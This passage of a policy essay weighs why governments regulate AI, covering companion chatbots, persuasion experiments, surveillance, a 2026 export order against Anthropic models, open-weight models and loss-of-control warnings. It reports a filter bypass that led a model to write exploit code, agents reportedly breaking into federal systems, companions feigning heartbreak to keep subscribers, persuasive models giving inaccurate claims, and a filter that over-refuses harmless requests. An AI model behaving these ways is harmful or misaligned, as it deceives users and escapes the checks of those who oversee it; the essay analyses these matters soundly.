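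Individual senators have introduced narrower bills. The SAFE KIDS Act, from the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Another bipartisan bill would ban romantic conversations between chatbots and children, as China does (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Civil-liberties groups object to some of these proposals, as in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

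The First Amendment may limit such laws, though it is unclear how far it protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that the output of the companion app Character.AI was speech. A mother had brought the suit after her 14-year-old son killed himself. It ended in a settlement, so no higher court decided the question.

The EU has taken a more general approach. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

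Suppose an AI companion pretends to be heartbroken so that a user pays for another month. This may meet the first three conditions, but losing a month's subscription fee is probably not significant harm. The proposed KIDS Act would cover such designs more directly for children. In the meantime, Italy's data protection authority has used privacy law. In 2025 it fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages.

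### Do similar rules support the harm view?

China, California and New York have very different political systems, yet all three require companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines, interrupt long sessions and respond to talk of suicide. The harm view predicts this, because teenagers in any country can become dependent on a companion chatbot. If the control view were right, California's officials would have shown much less interest in regulating these chatbots than China's.

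But the governments did not reach these rules independently. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt the parts they find useful. They add that the Character.AI case comes up frequently in Chinese discussions of AI and suicide, though China had not had a case as highly publicised. Xin and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University, wrote a report on how the United States governs AI companions.

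Copying weakens the evidence that similar rules provide for the harm view. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of seeing rules this similar were 80% under the harm view and 20% under the control view. Their similarity would then favour the harm view by four to one. If copying raised the chance under the control view to 60%, the ratio would fall to four to three.

Still, officials choose what to copy, and China's regulators took an interest in American rules written after teenagers died, when they had plenty of other American laws to borrow from. Their final rules also went further to protect children than their draft had. This moderately supports the harm view, and supports it more than the spread of social media limits does, because the exclusions are also very similar.

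Institutions explain more of the differences between countries' rules. China restricts designs that make adults dependent and requires an assessment before launch. American states mostly protect children and rely on lawsuits and penalties afterwards. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test AI companions for safety. Nearly a year later, it had not proposed a rule or taken enforcement action, according to Just Security.

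Officials acted before researchers had much evidence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people. The survey doesn't show whether AI made these children withdraw or whether already withdrawn children turned to it for company. Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may not be the cause. Other studies have found that short conversations with a chatbot ease loneliness. Only two of the AI conference papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched were about addiction.

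### Synthetic media and recommendation algorithms

China's earlier AI rules fit the control view better than its rules on companions do. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2023 rules on deepfakes, a service must register its algorithm and undergo a security assessment if it has "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise society (Han Kun Law Offices' survey of Chinese AI rules, 2026). Officials chose which services to examine by their power to influence and organise people, whether or not they had injured anyone. The companion rules add separate triggers based on a service's launch and its number of users.

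The deepfake rules also require companies to verify users' real identities. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels, some visible to people and some hidden in the file. The labels help officials see what is artificial and find who made it, though they don't stop fakes from spreading. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration drafted further rules for "digital virtual humans", according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

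Democracies require labels too. The EU's AI Act requires them for deepfakes, and South Korea and India adopted labelling rules that took effect in early 2026. Democracies can want labels for reasons that have little to do with keeping power, such as protecting pensioners from callers who imitate a grandchild's voice.

American law follows the institutions view most closely. Legislators were willing to limit both sexual and election deepfakes, but the courts blocked limits on the election ones. Congress required platforms to remove sexual deepfakes, with support from nearly all its members. California tried to limit deceptive deepfakes about elections, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down one of its laws under Section 230 and another under the First Amendment.

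### How well AI changes political opinions

Governments have more reason to limit AI persuasion if it works. The largest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about one of 707 political issues. Many then discussed the statement with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned people to different models and methods, and compared their later ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

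Conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. At least a third of the effect remained a month later. Combining the most persuasive methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point to AI's persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use plenty of facts increased it by 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination, nearly a third of the factual claims were inaccurate.

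Special training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. This matters for the control view because a government that can order OpenAI to change its product still can't recall a small model downloaded to thousands of laptops.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments on voters before real elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. It was much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from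 using facts.

AI can also persuade people of things that are false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was instructed to either increase or reduce their belief, and it did both about equally well. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

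These effects are large for political persuasion, but the researchers paid people to take part, and voters outside an experiment can close the chat window. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) tries to account for this with two experiments on 10,417 people. It estimates that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary methods. That would make AI a cheaper campaign tool but would not transform campaigning, unless people came to talk politics with chatbots they already used and trusted. Companion chatbots are the obvious candidates, since their users talk to them for hours without being paid.

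### Persuasion by governments

If governments objected to AI persuasion as such, they would limit their own use of it. Mostly they do the opposite.

Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested 8,221 Americans' responses to articles based on real covert propaganda. Most of the propaganda probably came from Russia and Iran. About 24% of people agreed with an article's main claim without reading it, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and nearly 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In 2023, DC Weekly, a website linked to a Russian influence campaign, began rewriting articles with AI. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that the site then published more articles on more subjects, and that its articles remained about as persuasive to readers.

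China appears to have similar ambitions. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state, discussed using AI to create lifelike online personas and influence opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company disputed the account, and the documents are better evidence of its plans than of its results.

Democratic governments do this too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israel's diaspora ministry had paid about $2 million for a covert campaign that targeted American lawmakers and used ChatGPT to write many of its posts. The ministry denied involvement. In January 2026 the White House published a photograph of an arrested protester that someone had altered to make her appear to be crying. It published the image openly, for an American audience.

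The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency could use persuasive techniques on a foreign public that the Act would forbid a company to use on a customer. China requires AI companies to uphold "core socialist values", so it regulates what a chatbot may persuade people of more than whether it may persuade them.

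This evidence favours the control view for political persuasion, but only moderately, since governments used propaganda long before AI and would use any new tool for it. The harm view is more plausible for commercial manipulation, where governments have less to gain. South Korea is an exception. Since January 2024 it has banned deepfakes in election campaigns for the 90 days before a vote, and the ban applies to the governing party's candidates as well as the opposition's. This fits the institutions view, because politicians who expect to lose power one day have a reason to accept limits on themselves.

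## AI that manufactures, watches, writes code or may escape control

Government support for AI in factories is consistent with all four views, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The details are more useful, particularly in Europe, where legislators relaxed the rules for AI in machines in the same law that banned a type of fake sexual content.

### Factories

In January 2026 eight Chinese ministries issued a plan called "AI plus manufacturing". By 2027 they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models. They also want 1,000 industrial agents (programs that carry out tasks such as scheduling on their own), 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 showcase applications. China Policy reports that officials regard AI as productive when it improves inspection, maintenance or energy use, and are suspicious of it when it only raises valuations. Li Lecheng,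 the industry minister, said that more than 30% of large industrial companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

The targets measure activity more than results, because a ministry can count 500 applications without knowing whether any factory makes better goods. The plan closely follows the real-economy doctrine, but it also fits the control view, since the machines stay on known sites with known owners.

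Chinese manufacturers do face some limits on replacing workers. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) mentions a Chinese court ruling that a company could not legally dismiss an employee because AI had taken over the job. The production view would not predict that ruling, but the harm view would, and the control view might if officials worry about what unemployed people will do.

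The EU's AI Act originally classed AI as high-risk if it kept a machine safe. Manufacturers would have had to satisfy both the Act and the EU's machinery law, and German companies in particular complained about proving the same thing twice. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that takes machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The machinery law will cover AI in machines instead, and the Commission can add safety requirements to it. The package also delays the rules for high-risk AI in other products until August 2028.

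The same package bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The harm view can explain both the ban and the exemption. The machinery law already requires safe design and, for some machines that learn, an outside inspection, whereas existing law did little to stop such images. The manufacturers' lobbying probably explains the timing of the exemption.

### Police cameras

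Surveillance is a better test because the control view predicts that governments afraid of unrest will buy it eagerly, while the harm view predicts that governments will limit it where it hurts innocent people.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman studied purchases by Chinese police. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, along with more high-resolution cameras.

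It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy more cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras look as if they caused protests. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that normally favours protests led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. However, the data came from news reports. If the areas with the most cameras also had the strictest censors, some of the apparent reduction may reflect protests that went unreported.

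The companies also benefited. In the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract, a company produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. This fits the production view, but a government that only wanted to build up an industry would have no reason to buy more in the months after a protest. The timing of these purchases is some of the best evidence for the control view.

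The same economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import facial recognition from China, particularly when they face unrest at home. Wang, a human rights researcher, writes that AI also helps Chinese platforms recognise coded language and catch posts before they spread widely. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a planned national online identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. Wang argues that surveillance in this way makes opposition to it harder, because its opponents have to find each other and organise where the state can see them.

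China limits how businesses use facial recognition. Since June 2025, companies may not insist on a face scan if another way of checking identity would work, and nobody may install facial recognition cameras in private spaces such as hotel rooms. The rules leave the police largely free to use cameras for public security. This exception fits the control view better than the harm view, which would explain limits on everyone.

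Democracies differ on police use of live facial recognition. The EU has banned it in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Britain announced in January 2026 that it would increase its fleet of live facial-recognition vans from 10 to 50. Crime and the technology are much the same in both places, so law and politics explain this difference better than harm or control does.

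### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

AI that writes software saves companies a lot of labour and doesn't need to persuade anyone, so on the production view, governments should promote it. But a model that can help an engineer find a flaw in a bank's software can also help a thief find it.

The American company Anthropic tried to separate these uses when it released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

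A week earlier, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that tells agencies to create a secret test of how well such models can hack. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that this scheme does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

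Ten days later, on 12 June, the government blocked access to two Anthropic models anyway. Its export control directive ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, described this as the first export control to target specific AI models.

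The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's filters and reported it. According to the administration, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same code.

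Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But it named the models it tested, so others can check at least part of its account, while the government has published no comparable evidence.

The Commerce Department loosened the controls in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of successful attacks on its filters, and computing power for testing.

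### Danger, rivalry or control?

The order exempted Americans, who can also commit computer crime. It covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic said several models from other companies could find the same flaws. If officials had feared only the danger, they would have had little reason to exempt Americans and would have had reason to restrict the other models too.

Rivalry does not seem to fully explain the focus on foreigners. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) called the order a major escalation of American efforts to hold back foreign adversaries' AI. But Anthropic already refused to sell its models in China and Russia, so most of the people who lost access lived in friendly countries. China was also no less of a rival by 30 June.

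The order may focus on foreigners because of the legal powers available to officials. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, and the Commerce Department has wide powers over exports. It has no comparable power to stop an American company from selling a chatbot to Americans. Officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 quickly would have used export law whatever their motive, so the order's wording is weak evidence that rivalry motivated it.

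The control view best explains how the episode ended. The underlying model was the same on 1 July as on 12 June, but the government would now see future models earlier, hear about failures sooner and have a company ready to repair them. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The better filter also matters and fits the harm view, so the two views can't be fully separated here.

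The harm and control views both predicted that officials would restrict hacking tools to vetted users, as they did with Mythos 5. The order is clearer evidence against a narrow production view, because the government cut off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A defender of that view could reply that the interruption was short.

### American rules since June

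The June order was the only measure in this series that forced a company to restrict a model.

| Date in 2026 | American measure | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No, the companies agreed to it |
| 2 June | Order creating a testing scheme for frontier models | No |
| 12 June | Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until 30 June |
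| August | Final terms of the testing scheme | No |
| 29 September | Industry accord, and an order renaming AI | No |

On the scale used for other technologies, the two Anthropic models scored at least 3 for restriction during those 18 days, because foreigners could use them only with the government's permission.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had wanted fast innovation without guardrails. The change has mostly involved cooperation. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about the scheme in early August. The government then kept the terms secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they were still unpublished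 on 10 September.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, asked the president to publish the terms. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) pointed out that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows how the government will test its model can prepare better than a small one that may have to guess. This seems to fit the institutions view, which emphasises well-connected companies, better than it fits a government determined to see every dangerous model.

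On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Technology companies signed a separate accord with the administration that day. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

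According to the institutions view, governments would permit such models until an incident caused alarm. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the August scheme came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. These incidents may have sped up the tests, but they did not lead to a compulsory rule. Alarm alone was apparently not enough when the White House and the companies favoured light rules and the race with China was a further reason for them.

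### The Pentagon and its supplier

Another American dispute was over whether the government could trust a supplier that kept some control over its product. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

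On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

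The argument resembles the one against Huawei, whose engineers could have changed a phone network with an update. But officials suspected Huawei because Beijing could give it orders, while the worry about Anthropic, an American company, was that it would follow its own policies instead of the Pentagon's. If the government's account is sincere, the government considers a useful product dangerous because someone other than the state can alter it, which is unusually direct evidence for the control view.

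Control may not have been the whole motive. The designation followed a dispute over contract terms, and in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The blacklisting was also not due to take effect until months later. Replacing software takes time, but a government that expected sabotage would have wanted to move faster.

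In June, the Commerce Department was able to get Fable 5 switched off and repaired only because Anthropic still had the control over the model that the Pentagon objected to. The two departments' positions are consistent if their concern is whose instructions the supplier follows. On that reading, American officials want a supplier that can change a model at any time but will do so only when the government agrees.

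### Models that nobody can withdraw

The military can run an open-weight model on its own computers without the maker interfering, which avoids the Pentagon's problem. But such a model makes the Commerce Department's problem much worse, because once people have downloaded it, no government can see everything they do with it, name every user, stop them or take the copies back. Open-weight models therefore fail on all four parts of controllability, so if the control view is right, China should be stricter about them than any other government.

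China encourages open-weight AI models. In June 2025 its industry ministry called for "high-level AI open-source communities", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Alibaba wants its Qwen models to become an "Android for the AI era", a free foundation that everyone else builds on. DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and the best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese.

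The United States is also friendly to open-weight models. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but exempted models whose parameters were already public. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, and the June 2026 order's ban on compulsory licences mentions publishing a model as well as releasing it. Both countries therefore tolerate the form of AI that is hardest to control, despite their rivalry and different political systems.

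The best reply from defenders of the control view is that China controls services more than models. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it and block forbidden answers, whichever model it uses. These rules cover most people, who will never run a large model themselves, but not an engineer who runs one on a few powerful graphics cards.

Chinese developers train political limits into their models before publishing them, but retraining can remove those limits. In February 2025, weeks after R1 appeared, the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. Anyone in China who obtains such a copy can ask it about the Tiananmen massacre without an internet connection.

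Officials may also think that today's models can't yet do enough damage to justify a ban. This is the most plausible reply, and if it is right, China can be expected to start restricting publication as models get better at hacking or at helping people build weapons. A Chinese government-backed risk framework warned in September 2025 that criminals could build on open models, but Beijing had announced no general ban on publishing them by early December 2026. The reply also implies that the size of the harm matters, which brings the control view closer to the harm view.

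The production view explains the Chinese policy more easily. American export controls leave Chinese companies short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve millions of foreign customers from their own data centres. If they publish a model, those customers can run it on their own hardware, and programmers around the world find faults and build tools for it. Beijing lets foreigners copy the models, but it is much stricter about letting them buy the companies and expertise needed to make new ones. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, on national security grounds, and barred Manus executives from leaving the country during the investigation, as Wang reports.

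The Fable 5 episode also raises the possibility that governments restrict the technologies they can reach more often than those they fear most, which is almost the opposite of what the control view predicts. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Moonshot has usually published its models' parameters, and Washington had no way to recall downloaded copies of a Chinese model. It could have Fable 5 switched off within hours, so it restricted that model.

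Open-weight models are strong evidence against the control view. A defender can answer that governments act at the last moment when control is still possible, but for an open-weight model that moment is just before publication, and neither Washington nor Beijing is known to inspect such models routinely at that stage. If they began to do so, the defender's answer would be a good one.

### Would Beijing build something it can't control?

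Many AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Some also want to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to prevent this, because a superintelligence that nobody could control might push the Communist Party aside. He reasons that leaders who will not tolerate a challenge from a technology billionaire are unlikely to let a company build something that could overthrow them. Elon Musk has said he made much the same point to Chinese officials during a visit in 2023.

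The argument applies the control view to the most extreme case. Its strongest part is that Beijing can stop its companies, as it showed with Ant and the tutoring industry. Its weak part is the assumption that China's leaders believe both that superintelligence is possible and that China could not control it.

Matthew Johnson argues in an article for the Jamestown Foundation that the Chinese government is already pursuing AGI. In 2017 the State Council's AI plan listed general models among its research aims. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute with general AI in its name, whose task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and offered subsidies to winning projects that set up there,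 and Shanghai began its own programme in April 2025.

This is good evidence that Chinese governments pay for research into general AI, but weaker evidence that the national leadership has chosen superintelligence as a goal. The Chinese term for general AI can also describe general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and a competition in Anhui for useful applications probably used it in that sense. Johnson accepts that Xi Jinping did not use the term in his 2018 speech on AI, and has to infer Xi's "tacit endorsement" in 2025. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading models and agents through science, industry and government.

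Tegmark and Johnson could both be right about what leaders want. A government can fear AI that escapes control and still fund AGI if it thinks it can control its own version. Li Lecheng insists that AI must remain "controlled by people", and the city and ministry programmes are based on the assumption that this is possible.

Wanting control can be a reason to build AGI first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China's leaders see a 10% chance of losing power if China builds AGI and a 20% chance if only the United States does. Leaders who cared only about staying in power would build it. They would stop only if they came to think their own system was the greater danger, say at 30%, or if they expected the Americans to stop too. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends on how officials judge these two risks, not just on whether they want control.

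Governments' treatment of weaker agents gives some indication of how they may treat stronger ones. In March 2026, Chinese authorities warned government offices and state banks against installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer, read files and send messages. At about the same time, local governments, including one in Shenzhen, offered support to businesses that built products with it. Officials were more narrowly cautious than Tegmark's argument would lead us to expect, keeping the agent away from state secrets while promoting it elsewhere, though nobody thinks OpenClaw could overthrow a government.

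### Warnings and binding limits

Chinese leaders now warn openly about losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes his remarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, chose encouraging statements for the collection, but some come from senior officials. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway horse and said people must be able to press a stop button.

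In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay whose title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

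"Loss of control" may mean different things in Beijing and California. Wang writes that Chinese officials count ideological control and the security of the regime as central to AI safety. On that view, a chatbot that criticises Xi and an agent that copies itself to another computer would both be safety failures. In May 2026 China and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", but Wang doubts that the two governments have the same dangers in mind.

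A binding limit might forbid companies to train a model above a certain level of ability without permission, and give inspectors the power to check and to punish. China had published no such rule by early December 2026. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in China and exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so a laboratory could train a far more capable model without the approval that a modest public chatbot needs. The rules make sense if officials are worried about what citizens will read, but they would be a poor way to stop a model from escaping the laboratory.

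The warnings still have some value as evidence, because officials repeat what Xi says and may later write rules to match, as they did with the real-economy doctrine. But talk of danger also supports China's claim to a larger role in governing AI worldwide, and China gives up nothing by talking this way while the subsidies continue.

Most legal duties that mention loss of control come from places whose leaders have less reason to fear losing power. Since August 2025, the EU has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice for them lists loss of control alongside hacking and weapons. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Neither law sets a level of model ability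 at which companies have to stop.
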